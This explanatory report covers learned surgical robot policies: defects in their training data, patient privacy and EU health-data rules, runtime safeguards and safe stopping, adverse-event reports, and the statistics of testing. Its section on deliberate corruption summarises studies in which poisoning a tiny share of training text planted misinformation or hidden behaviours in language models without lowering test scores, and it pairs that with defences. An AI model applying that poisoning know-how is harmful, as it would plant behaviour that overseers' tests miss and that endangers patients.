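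Outsiders usually cannot tell whether this has happened. Of the 188 studies that Carstens and colleagues reviewed, 136 did not mention how they selected their data. Only 20 detailed what they had excluded, such as frames with heavy smoke or a dirty lens. Hospitals add to the problem by not recording surgery routinely, as *Appendix300* points out. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) warns that constant recording and evaluation could discourage teams from taking on high-risk cases.

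Robots need to learn from the moments that editors cut from surgical videos. When blood covers the lens, a surgeon stops, withdraws the endoscope and cleans it. If the editors removed every such scene, the policy has no example of this response and may continue with the next routine movement while the lens is covered. The SRT-H team addressed this problem by staging mistakes and recording the recovery, but Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that Open-H-Embodiment consists mostly of successful demonstrations. They want future contributors to add failures, partly because simulators are trained on the same videos. A simulator trained mostly on successes may show a poor grasp as secure, and a developer could then approve a policy that drops tissue in real surgery.

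### Who the patients are

Public medical data include few patients from some groups. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) examined 1.1 million public images of skin. Most showed types II and III on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Types V and VI were rare, and only about 3% of the images showed children. Many images had no labels for skin type or age, so the researchers estimated these with software and found much the same distribution as in the labelled images. They concluded that the bias comes from how people collect the images. This is plausible, but the agreement is weaker evidence if the software was trained on the labelled images.

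Often nobody can check the data for bias because patients' characteristics are missing. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 192 datasets used to validate eye-imaging products on the market in Europe, Australia and America. Age was available for 52% of the datasets, sex for 51% and ethnicity for 21%. Reporting is worse for surgical video, where only 14 of the studies in Carstens and colleagues' review reported patient characteristics.

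Aletta, the blood-drawing robot, finds veins with near-infrared light and ultrasound, so collections of skin photographs don't show how well it works on dark skin, though they do give reason to check. If its vein detection were weaker for one group, the robot could misplace the needle or turn those patients away more often. The published success rate leaves out patients the robot turns away, so unequal refusals would stay hidden unless Vitestro or the hospitals counted refusals by group.

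### Wrong labels

The policy learns from labels what a recording shows, such as which phase of an operation is under way. Labelling takes expert time, so developers often use software for most of it. For Open-H-Embodiment, people labelled the phases in 500 minutes of gallbladder surgery and 1,000 minutes of hysterectomy. Nelson and colleagues then trained a network on these labels and used it to label both collections in full: 80 hours of gallbladder surgery and 124 hours of hysterectomy. On recordings not used in training, the network labelled the phase correctly about 65% of the time for gallbladder surgery and 75% for hysterectomy. It labelled individual gestures in gallbladder surgery correctly 56% of the time.

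Roughly a third of the machine-made phase labels for gallbladder surgery are therefore wrong. In a system like SRT-H, one network chooses the next task and another carries it out. If many frames from before clipping are labeled "cutting", the first network may choose cutting while the artery is still open, and the second will then make the cut correctly but too early. SRT-H rarely chose the wrong task, but its team had recorded each task separately in the laboratory and knew what each recording contained.

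Human labels can also be unreliable. *Objective technical skills assessment in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* found that several studies did not fully describe the annotators' expertise or how well they agreed with each other. *Artificial intelligence in the operating room*, another review, names the annotation method and the choice of videos as the main weaknesses of the studies it covers. A large dataset partly averages out random labeling errors, but not consistent ones. If an annotator always marks the end of a grasp slightly early, the policy will learn to let go early.

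### Wrong movements in the record

Chen and colleagues estimated movements from video. A constant error in these estimates does little harm, but an error that varies between frames adds false movement. If the estimated position is 6 millimetres too deep in one frame and 8 in the next, the record contains a 2-millimetre movement that did not happen. Chen and colleagues limited the damage by capping extreme values at the 98th percentile, which removes large jumps but not small errors.

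Recordings from the robot itself can also be misleading. A surgeon at a console can press a pedal, called a clutch, to disconnect the hand controls from the instruments, then move the controls to a more comfortable position while the instruments stay still. If a developer trains a robot on the control movements without removing these parts of the recording, the robot learns to move its instruments at moments when the surgeon kept them still.

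Teams without access to a robot's internal data use external sensors. *MIDAS* (Weerasinghe, Roodabeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses magnetic sensors on the hand controls and a camera to track the surgeon's fingers. The sensors closely matched a research robot's own readings. When the camera lost sight of the fingers, the software filled gaps of up to a second with a smooth curve and longer gaps by repeating the last known position. The team used these data to recognise gestures, where a short run of repeated positions does little harm, but a policy trained to copy the data would learn to pause in the middle of a movement.

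The robotics company Humynex dealt with the same problem by marking the guesses. In *HumynexSurg-1*, Huang, Matlock and Reich (2026) recorded liposuction on pig tissue and inferred the surgeon's actions from the position of the hand in a side video. The hand was visible in 78% to 90% of frames, depending on the session. A flag marks each remaining frame as an estimate, so developers can skip it. The dataset contains only 36 minutes of recordings from one surgeon, who is also the company's chief executive, and the company hopes to sell it.

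Video and movement data must also match in time. *Sensorium* (Mazza, Rodriguez and Speidel, 2026) describes software that pairs each camera frame with the nearest robot reading and rejects recordings with too large a gap. Across 1,516 recordings, the gap was below 18 milliseconds at least 95% of the time in every group. An instrument moving at 50 millimetres a second would travel 0.9 millimetres in 18 milliseconds, but 17.5 millimetres in 350 milliseconds, the lag of the first depth sensor in the rabbit study. However, the software compares timestamps, so it would miss a delay that occurs before the sensor stamps its reading.

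### Who recorded it, and how

Some defects would do less harm if developers knew about them. Weerasinghe and colleagues point out that two research assistants without clinical training recorded all of *ImitateCholec*, the pig gallbladder dataset, on a single robot. The assistants may have done the task well, but a developer who mistakes the recordings for surgeons' work could wrongly assume that a policy trained on them reflects surgeons' judgment.

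*Use of artificial intelligence in the analysis of digital videos* reviewed 122 studies of surgical video and found that many left out key information about the contents of their datasets. Open-H-Embodiment has a standard form for each contribution, which records the robot, the operator's skill, how the video was matched to movement, and whether positions are absolute or relative. Contributors can also note when the recorded operator controlled only some of the instruments in view. Without that note, a developer might pair one person's movements with an instrument in someone else's hand.

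### Deliberate corruption

The defects described so far are accidental, but someone could also alter medical training data on purpose. Recent studies suggest that altering a small amount can be enough to change a model's behaviour. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) found that replacing 0.001% of a language model's training text with medical misinformation made the model more likely to repeat medical errors, yet it scored as well on standard medical tests as a model trained on the original text. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 altered documents could plant an unwanted behaviour in language models of very different sizes. A larger dataset therefore doesn't necessarily weaken the effect of altered documents.

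Neither study involved a robot, and the numbers may not apply to policies that learn from video and movement. The more worrying result for surgery is that ordinary tests did not reveal the change. A corrupted policy might perform well in every tested case but move dangerously in an unusual one.

Developers have several defences, and each covers only part of the problem:

- **Provenance records** show where each recording came from and who changed it. If a source turns out to be bad, the developer can find its recordings and retrain without them.
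- **Signed datasets** carry a digital signature computed from the files. If anyone alters a file afterwards, the signature no longer matches. A signature says nothing about whether the data were sound when the contributor signed them.
- **Screening** looks for implausible content, either in the data before training or in what the trained model produces. Alber and colleagues did the latter: they compared the language model's answers with a database of medical facts and caught about 92% of the harmful text. No such reference exists for surgical movements, although software can reject recordings with speeds or positions that the robot could not have reached.

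Nelson and colleagues capped their largest contributor for balance, and the cap also limits how far one bad source can shape the policy.

### Consent and privacy

Before a hospital shares recordings, it normally de-identifies them by removing details that point to a person. One method under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is to delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names, full-face photographs, device serial numbers and dates more exact than the year. With surgical video, the hospital also has to remove any sound, any patient details printed on the picture, and the frames from outside the body, which may show faces.

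A rare disease, an unusual implant or distinctive anatomy can still identify a patient to someone with other records to compare. The recordings also contain information about staff. Five datasets in Open-H-Embodiment record the operator's gaze 120 times a second, and *HumynexSurg-1* includes everything the surgeon said. Removing patients' age, sex and country to protect their privacy also makes unequal performance harder to find. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* suggests publishing totals for the whole dataset when individual details are too sensitive.

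Withdrawing consent may not remove all of a patient's data from use. The hospital can delete the recording and omit it from the next release if it kept a key linking the recording to the patient, but it cannot retrieve copies that other people have downloaded. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful. The weights of a policy trained on the recording still reflect it after the hospital deletes it, even though they contain no video files. Retraining from the start without the recording removes its influence, but also requires repeating the safety tests. Machine unlearning methods are faster because they adjust the existing weights, but it is difficult to prove that they remove all of the recording's influence.

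The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If a developer used the data unlawfully, a regulator may order the developer to erase the dataset or even the model.

#### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will create a new way to access medical records. Its main rules on secondary use, meaning use for purposes other than the patient's own care, apply from March 2029. For some types of data, including genetic and clinical trial data, they apply from March 2031.

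A researcher or company will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. Permits can cover training and testing algorithms for medical devices, but not advertising or decisions that harm people, such as raising their insurance premiums. Permit holders will work inside a secure computing environment and may take out only results that contain no personal data. They will receive anonymous data unless their purpose requires pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Nobody may download and republish the records, so the shared data will not be open data. Given the Board's 2024 opinion, a developer may also have to show that a trained policy contains no personal data before taking it out.

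The system does not require patients' consent, but patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason. An opt-out does not affect permits issued earlier, and member states may make exceptions for certain public purposes.

The regulation covers health records and data that medical devices generate automatically. The device data seem to include a surgical robot's kinematics, which manufacturers now mostly keep to themselves. Companies that develop health products can be required to share data, but the regulation also protects trade secrets, so it is uncertain how much robot data will become available. The regulation doesn't require hospitals to film operations they don't already film.

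### The case for open data

Most surgical data are still private. *Deep learning approaches to surgical video segmentation and object detection* (2025) reviewed 58 studies. Of these, 45 had built their own datasets, and 37 of the 45 kept them private, so outsiders cannot check the labels. The median dataset in the review had 42.5 videos, so many groups are separately repeating expensive work on a small scale.

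We know about many of these defects only because someone published the data or documented the problems. Anyone can read that a third of certain labels in Open-H-Embodiment are wrong, or that two assistants recorded *ImitateCholec*. A manufacturer's private data may be better or worse, but a hospital buying the robot cannot tell. Releasing data and models also lets other groups repeat a result or test a model. The rabbit team could try GR00T-H on its own task because the developers had released it, and the team found a weakness that the developers' tests had not covered.

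The other benefit is wider coverage, since one manufacturer has data only from its own robots and customers. GR00T-H's performance dropped less on the unfamiliar wound, which suggests that wider coverage helps. But most of Open-H-Embodiment currently comes from CMR Surgical, so even the largest open collection depends heavily on one company's willingness to share.

Public data are not necessarily representative. The 1.1 million public skin images mostly showed light skin. Many groups use Cholec80 partly because so little else is available. *Appendix300* is a small example of more deliberate collection, with 330 appendix operations from five institutions and information about each patient. Developers can use it to test whether a system works equally well across hospitals and patients, although it contains video without the kinematics that a robot would need.

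## How do these robots fail in use, and what stops a failure?

A robot trained on good recordings can still injure a patient if blood covers its camera, its policy picks the wrong movement or an arm responds too late. Developers therefore add runtime safeguards, which are checks that run separately from the policy and can limit, alter or stop the robot's movements during use. Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues point out in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation* that a doctor can often catch a wrong diagnostic suggestion before acting on it, but surgical software guides irreversible actions. Many safeguards use the same cameras and joint sensors as the policy, so one faulty sensor can make both fail.

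### Faulty sensing

| Fault | Usual safeguard | Where the safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke or blood obscures the lens | Software scores the clarity of the image and pauses the policy below a threshold | A thin film can hide a small vessel without lowering the score enough |
| An instrument or tissue blocks the view | A second camera, or an estimate of where the hidden object is | Both cameras can lose the view, and hidden tissue can move |
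| The camera, robot or patient shifts after calibration | Staff or software check the position of a known marker | A marker fixed to bone does not follow soft tissue |
| A drive cable stretches | Software compares the motor reading with the instrument tip in the image | The comparison needs a clear view of the tip |
| Two sensors disagree | Software pauses the robot or discards one reading | With only two sensors, it may discard the correct one |

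Many surgical robots move their instruments with cables and calculate the position of the instrument's tip from the rotation of motors outside the patient. If a cable stretches, the tip falls short of the calculated position. A policy that uses camera images can correct for this as the tip nears the tissue, but a no-go zone that relies on the motor readings alone will be in the wrong place.

Averaging is an unreliable way to combine readings from two sensors that differ. If one measures the tissue as 40 millimetres away and the other as 46, the average of 43 is wrong even when one of them is exactly right. With a third sensor, the software can take the middle value, which helps unless two sensors are wrong in the same way, as when smoke causes two cameras to give similar wrong depths.

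Learned policies have difficulty judging depth even when the view is clear. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of policy to grasp a surgical thread trailing from a silicone pad, using a low-cost robot arm and two cameras. Each policy succeeded in 50% to 75% of its 20 attempts. In 20% to 35% of attempts, the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it. These errors persisted as the team increased the number of demonstrations from 32 to 160, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the images carry too little information about depth.

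Removing either camera lowered the success rate of all four policies. The side camera helped mainly with depth, and the camera on the arm helped with alignment. The team trained separate policies for each single-camera arrangement. A robot that lost a camera during a procedure would still be running a policy trained on two, so it would probably do worse than the single-camera policies did.

Motion sensors can help software detect errors when the lens is dirty, as Weerasinghe and colleagues note, but they measure the instrument, not the tissue. They can also drift. The compass in the sensor units that Yee and colleagues clipped to their instruments drifted in the operating room, so the team gave the policy only each instrument's depth and its angles relative to gravity. They used the compass heading only to calculate movements within 1.6-second windows, in which drift was at most 0.06 degrees.

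### Confidence in unfamiliar situations

Distribution shift can lead a policy to choose badly even when the image is perfectly clear. One might hope that its confidence would then fall. A network that chooses between tasks gives each one a score $z_i$ and usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax formula converts scores of 8, 2 and 1 for "clip", "cut" and "wait" into a 99.7% probability for "clip". It compares the tasks only with one another and doesn't measure how closely the image resembles the training data, so an image of an unfamiliar duct can produce the same scores and the same probability. A diffusion policy has a similar weakness because it turns random numbers into a plausible-looking movement whatever image it receives.

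In the rabbit study, the network meant to identify the phase of the operation failed when the images differed from its training data. When the team ran it on a rabbit cadaver, it jumped to the final phase within a median of 10.6 seconds. The phases always occur in the same order, so the team had designed the output to move only forward. This prevents the output from switching back and forth between phases, but it also makes a premature jump permanent. In the simulator, a policy that relied on such a network completed its approach in 25% of runs, compared with 81% when it received the correct phase.

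*Human-Supervised AI-Driven Smart Actuator System for Minimally Invasive Surgical Robotics* (Saxena and Saxena, 2025) proposes that a robot act on its own only while the surgeon holds down a pedal and the software's confidence is high. The paper describes a concept and includes no experiments. The pedal is a sound idea because the surgeon can release it quickly. The confidence check works only if the software's confidence falls in unfamiliar situations.

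Developers can measure unfamiliarity separately. One method uses the list of numbers, $z$, by which a network summarises an image, and calculates its distance from the training images:

$$D^2=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average summary in the training data and $\Sigma$ describes how the summaries vary around it. A large $D$ means the image is unusual, so the robot can pause. Another method trains several policies from different random starting points and pauses the robot when their predicted movements differ too much.

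Both methods can miss the rare bile duct described in the previous section. Its image may have ordinary colours, lighting and texture, and policies trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake. Both methods also raise false alarms. A detector that runs five times a second and wrongly flags 1% of normal images would interrupt the robot every 20 seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces the interruptions but delays the response to a real problem.

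An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to failure. In the rabbit study, the surgeon checked six measurements of the starting positions. In one of the three successful runs, all six were within the range of the demonstrations. In the other two, only four were, so a rule requiring all six would have cancelled both operations.

### How small errors add up

When a policy makes a wrong movement, the robot ends up in a position that the demonstrators rarely reached. Its next prediction is then less reliable, which can take it further off course. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 how much this can cost in the worst case. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 (no problem) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the situations that the demonstrator would encounter, the policy departs from the demonstrator's choice with an average probability of $\epsilon$ per step. Its expected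 total cost then satisfies

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\epsilon T^2$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's own cost. The square appears because the first error can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil every step after it. A task twice as long can therefore have four times the extra cost.

The longest of the three rabbit runs lasted 34.2 seconds at five steps a second, which makes 171 steps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step has an independent 0.1% chance of an error. The chance of at least one error is

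$$1-(1-0.001)^{171}\approx 0.16$$

or about 16%. A ten-minute procedure at the same pace would have 3,000 steps and a 95% chance. To keep the chance below 1% over 171 steps, the robot could make no more than about one error in 17,000 steps.

The result depends on whether the 0.1% error rate applies to each step or each prediction. The rabbit robot carried out three steps from each prediction, so it made only about 57 predictions in that run. If the rate applies to predictions, the chance of at least one error falls to about 5.5%. Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because smoke that spoils one image usually spoils the next. If errors cluster in this way, fewer procedures contain an error at the same average rate, but those that do may contain several in a row.

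How much an error matters depends on whether the robot recovers. With $T=171$ steps and an error rate of $\epsilon=0.1\%$, the bound allows an extra cost of up to $\epsilon T^2=0.001\times171^2\approx29$, equivalent to 29 steps at the worst possible cost. If the robot recovers after an average of $k$ steps, the extra cost is roughly $\epsilon Tk$, which grows in proportion to the length of the task, not its square. Recovering in three seconds, or 15 steps, reduces the figure from 29 to about 2.6.

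In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell described a way to train a robot to recover from mistakes. The developer runs the policy, asks an expert what the right movement would have been in each situation it reached, and retrains it with those answers added to its training data. The staged mistakes in SRT-H's training data serve a similar purpose. SRT-H picked the right correction 70% of the time, so if its attempts were independent, three in a row would all be wrong in 2.7% of cases.

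Self-correction does not make the first error less likely, and it cannot rejoin a duct the robot has cut. If one in ten of the errors in the example above were irreversible, 1.7% of runs would contain at least one irreversible error, however well the robot recovered from the others.

Developers can also remove inputs that cause errors to compound. Yee and colleagues did not give their policy data on how far the instrument's jaws were open, because a policy with that data learns to keep closing jaws that are already closed.

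### Limits on movement

A no-go zone is a region around a structure, such as an artery, that the instrument must not enter. The controller compares each command with the zone's boundary and blocks any that would move the instrument across it. If the zone comes from a scan taken before surgery, it can be in the wrong place once the surgeon moves the organ.

A force limit slows or stops the arm when it pushes too hard. This limit suits an ultrasound robot, which presses a blunt probe against the skin and can lift it away. Force limits are less useful inside the body, where many instruments have no force sensor at the tip. Software estimates the force from the motors instead, and friction in the cables distorts the estimate. Scissors and electrosurgical tools can also do serious damage with very little force.

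Joint limits keep a robot arm away from positions it cannot reach or hold safely. A joint-limit check worked as designed when it stopped the fourth rabbit run, but a person then had to finish the operation.

The rabbit robot was also set to stop if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 millimetres from the point where it passed through the body wall. Under the policy's control the shaft never strayed more than 0.84 millimetres, and every reading above 5 millimetres that day came while a person was steering. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the limit would have stopped the policy.

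Electric current needed stricter checks. The policy's false-fire rate on held-out recordings was 1.9%, within the team's limit of 5%. During the operations, current could flow only if the jaws were closed, the signal was repeated and exceeded a threshold, the system was armed, and the operator's interlock allowed it.

In the logs from the three completed runs, the jaws were closed in all 108 readings taken while current was flowing. But none of the four automatic conditions identifies the tissue between the jaws, so the operator was the only protection against cutting the wrong structure.

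All these limits take time to act. The arms in the rabbit study took 85 milliseconds to begin responding to a command. At the controller's top speed of 50 millimetres a second, an instrument travels about 4 millimetres in that time. A no-go zone therefore needs a margin at least that wide, or the arm has to slow down as it approaches. A brake that bypasses the normal controller can act sooner, but the arm still needs some distance to stop.

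### A filter that changes unsafe commands

Blocking a command outright can leave the robot stuck next to the tissue it needs to reach. A safety filter instead replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. Saxena and Saxena propose a type that relies on control barrier functions. The developer defines a safety margin $h(x)$, where $x$ is the robot's current state. The margin is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter then solves

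$$\min_u \lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha h(x)$$

Here $u_{\text{policy}}$ is the policy's command, $u$ is the command the robot will carry out, $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how fast the margin may shrink. The maximum speed at which the robot may approach the edge falls as it gets closer.

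Suppose an instrument must stay at least 2 millimetres from an artery, so $h$ is the distance minus 2, and suppose $\alpha$ is 2 per second. When the tip is 7 millimetres away, $h$ is 5 and the tip may approach at up to 10 millimetres a second. If the policy commands 20 millimetres a second, the filter reduces the approach speed to 10 and leaves any sideways movement unchanged. At a distance of 3 millimetres the limit is 2 millimetres a second, and at 2 millimetres the tip may not come any closer.

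Saxena and Saxena also propose a predictive safety filter, which checks further ahead. It uses a model of the robot and the tissue to simulate the next few seconds, and allows a command only if the robot could still return to safety afterwards. This blocks a movement that is harmless now but would trap the instrument behind an organ.

Saxena and Saxena describe the constraints in such filters as provable, but the proof applies to the mathematical model and assumes its inputs are right. If the software places the artery 3 millimetres too far away, the tip can touch the artery while the filter still calculates a 3-millimetre gap and permits a slow approach. Developers can widen the margin to allow for this error, but a wide margin may leave the robot no room to work in the small area around the cystic duct. Several constraints can also conflict, so that no command satisfies them all and the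 robot needs some other response.

### Lost connections and intruders

If the policy runs on a computer beside the patient, the robot can keep working when the hospital's network fails, but a supervisor in another building can no longer watch it or take over. If the policy runs on a distant server, the robot also stops receiving commands.

The standard protection is a watchdog, a timer that starts a fallback response when too many regularly scheduled messages fail to arrive. A watchdog may not detect a connection that is slow but still working. Messages may arrive on time while the video is two seconds old, and a supervisor watching that video would react to a bleed two seconds late. The software therefore also has to check when each image was taken.

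Guzman and colleagues warn that a security breach during surgery could have immediate and severe consequences. An intruder might alter commands, change the video or load different software. Encryption and authentication make this harder, and signed updates allow the robot to reject altered software. Someone with a stolen password may still get past these defences, so it helps to enforce limits on speed, position and force in a part of the robot that an intruder cannot change over the network. An intruder could also cause harm just by interrupting the robot at a critical moment.

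### When stopping is dangerous

A safe state is a condition the robot can enter after a fault without adding to the patient's danger. A hospital transport robot can usually stop, as long as it doesn't block a doorway during an emergency. An ultrasound robot can lift its probe. A blood-drawing robot can withdraw the needle, but someone or something also has to release the tourniquet.

An emergency stop on a factory machine must end with the power off. The machine either loses power at once or comes to a controlled halt first. A third kind of stop keeps the motors on so that the arm holds its position, but standards for industrial machinery do not allow it as an emergency stop. Cutting the power makes sense for a machine that might crush a worker, but a surgical instrument may be holding a blood vessel shut and could release it if the power goes off.

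The right response to a failure depends on what each instrument is doing, and a general stop button does not take this into account. If a robot has just damaged an artery, stopping the robot leaves the artery bleeding until someone presses on it or clamps it. If the instrument is already clamping the artery, opening its jaws would restart the bleeding. If the jaws are pulling on tissue, holding them still can tear the tissue as the patient breathes.

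A catheter in an artery has no obviously safe position. If it stays in place, it can obstruct blood flow, and clots can form on its surface. Pulling it out can injure the vessel wall or dislodge a clot. A guidewire that has bent under pressure can also spring forward after the motors stop. During stroke treatment, the patient loses more brain tissue with any pause, even if the catheter itself does no harm.

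A developer therefore has to plan a fallback for each stage of a procedure, such as keeping a clamp closed, releasing a grip or withdrawing the instrument along the path it entered by. Each of these still needs power and working sensors, which may be what failed. Many of these fallbacks will also end with a person taking over, and the next section covers whether staff can do that in time.

### What the incident reports show

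Learned surgical policies have no record in patients yet. The available reports mainly concern teleoperated robots and software that advises a surgeon. They are still useful because an autonomous robot can have the same broken cables and failed cameras, but without a surgeon operating the controls.

In the United States, most information about these failures comes from MAUDE, an FDA database of suspected problems with medical devices. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, and anyone else may do so. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10,624 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They described 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. American surgeons performed more than 1.74 million robotic procedures between 2007 and 2013, and the great majority had no reported problem.

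| Reported problem | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Team switched to non-robotic surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 2.4% |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 1.6% |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 8.6% |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 61.6% |
| Video or imaging problems | 275 | 18 | 0 | 52.7% |

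Some reports appear in more than one row, and about 5,000 others describe malfunctions outside these groups. "Unintended operation" includes both uncontrolled movements and instruments that did not respond. It accounts for 10.1% of all reports in the full table but 8.6% in the paper's abstract. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* repeats the 8.6% figure.

The last two rows, system errors and video problems, are the most relevant to autonomy. These failures were fairly rare, but when they happened the team usually had to stop using the robot or postpone the operation. Surgeons could switch to another technique because they were already in charge of the procedure. An autonomous robot that loses its video loses most of the information its policy needs.

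A report of an injury does not establish its cause. For most of the deaths, Alemzadeh and colleagues found little or no information about what happened. The reports attributed about 34% of deaths to the inherent risks or complications of surgery and 7% to operators' mistakes. About 62% of the injury reports made before 2013 involved a malfunction, but the malfunction may not have caused the injury in every case.

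The number of reports is also a poor guide to whether robots are becoming more dangerous. Reports rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 procedures in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, while injuries and deaths stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 from 2007 onwards. In 2012 the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables, and publicity about robotic surgery in 2013 probably prompted further reports. Many incidents never reach the database, so the true rates are likely higher.

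A newer analysis, *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025), covers only the da Vinci. It found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, when surgeons used the robot in an estimated 15.9 million procedures. That is about 420 reports per 100,000 procedures, including 55 injuries and 3 deaths. The combined rate of injuries and deaths is lower than in the earlier study, but differences in reporting could account for some or all of the gap.

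Hsieh and Huang also found that the da Vinci SP, which operates through a single incision, had about 30 times the reported injury rate of the X and Xi models and six times the reported death rate. The difference could reflect the device itself, the kinds of operation surgeons use it for, or a greater readiness to report problems with a newer machine. Hsieh and Huang call for registries that follow patients from the start, which would help to separate these explanations.

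*Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 adverse events in reports on robot-assisted hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failure during surgery accounted for 304 of them (56%). The paper selected reports by product class and type of operation, not by level of autonomy, so the total does not show whether robots that cut bone by themselves fail more often than those that guide a surgeon's hand.

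#### The sinus navigation system

In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined devices that use artificial intelligence. Its main example was TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. TruDi is not a robot, because the surgeon holds the instruments. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, announced that it had added machine learning to the software, which identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points the surgeon chooses.

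In the roughly three years before that change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then it has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that the system showed instruments in the wrong place. In two cases an artery was damaged and the patient had a stroke. Both patients have sued, alleging that the artificial intelligence contributed.

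Reuters could not verify these allegations. Acclarent denies the claims in both lawsuits, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, told Reuters that no credible evidence links the technology to any injury. The increase in reports is striking, but nobody can calculate whether the rate of problems rose without the number of operations before and after the change. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records a recall that began in September 2023, but a recall doesn't by itself show that machine learning was at fault.

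If the allegations are true, the same sensing failure would also endanger a patient under an autonomous robot. A surgeon has some chance of noticing that the display doesn't match the anatomy, but a robot that used the same wrong position for both its policy and its no-go zones could move into an artery without either one stopping it.

Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of devices that use artificial intelligence. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mention software, algorithms or programming, but establishing whether the software failed requires investigation. Sixteen reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16, concluded that the device had missed only one, and attributed some of the others to data display problems. It declined to explain fully what had gone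 wrong in each case, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions.

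## How much testing would show that one is safe?

Until learned surgical policies have a record in patients, evidence about them has to come from tests. Developers usually begin in a simulator and move on to phantoms, removed tissue, live animals and then people. Each stage is more realistic than the last but slower and more expensive, so the most realistic tests tend to have the fewest runs.

| Stage | What it adds | What it cannot reveal |
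|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Thousands of runs without risk to anyone | Problems with anything the simulation leaves out or gets wrong |
| Phantom | The real robot, with its cameras, cables and delays | How living tissue bleeds, tears and stretches |
| Ex vivo tissue | Real texture and anatomy | How the robot copes with a heartbeat, breathing and bleeding |
| Live animal | Circulation, breathing and a period of recovery | How it copes with human anatomy and disease |
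| First human use | Patients and hospital staff | Injuries too rare for a small trial, and harm that appears after follow-up ends |

A simulation can leave out much of the real setting. *SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that takes over a retractor, an instrument that holds tissue aside, from a surgeon's hand. The team tested it on 50 simulated arrangements and on 50 real ones beside an abdominal phantom. The simulated scene contained a hand but no abdomen or operating room. The simulator also supplied an exact outline of the instrument. On the real robot, a separate network has to find that outline in the camera image, so the simulated runs could not expose that network's mistakes.

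A simulator can also overestimate risk. In Yee and colleagues' rabbit study, the chosen policy pushed an instrument's shaft too far from its entry point in 19% of simulated runs, but never did so in about 18 minutes on a rabbit cadaver or in the live animals.

Blood-drawing robots have gone furthest in human testing. Rutgers' *First clinical trial of an automated blood drawing and testing device* reports that an early machine had an 87% success rate in 31 people. Vitestro planned to test its robot, Aletta, on 10,000 patients in five phases, according to the trade magazine MLO. Few surgical teams could recruit that many patients, because surgery is longer and riskier than a blood draw, which takes minutes and rarely does serious harm.

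### Eight successes, or three out of four

Suppose a robot fails with probability $p$ in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, set this chance equal to a small value, such as 5%, and solve for $p$. The result is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

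$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For SRT-H, which was tested on eight gallbladders, the upper bound on the failure rate is $1-0.05^{1/8}\approx0.31$. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still complete eight in a row about one time in twenty.

With more runs, the bound comes close to $3/n$, a shortcut called the rule of three. In *How to do it*, a thyroid surgeon recommends it for explaining the risk of complications that the surgeon's own patients have not yet had. To bring the bound on the failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs in total if one failed.

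The robot also needs a failure rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. It would complete 3,000 runs without a failure only 5% of the time if its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, and 74% of the time if the rate were 1 in 10,000.

The rabbit policy completed three of four appendectomies. An exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 19% to 99%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses an approximation called the Wilson interval for its ten-run tests:

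$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

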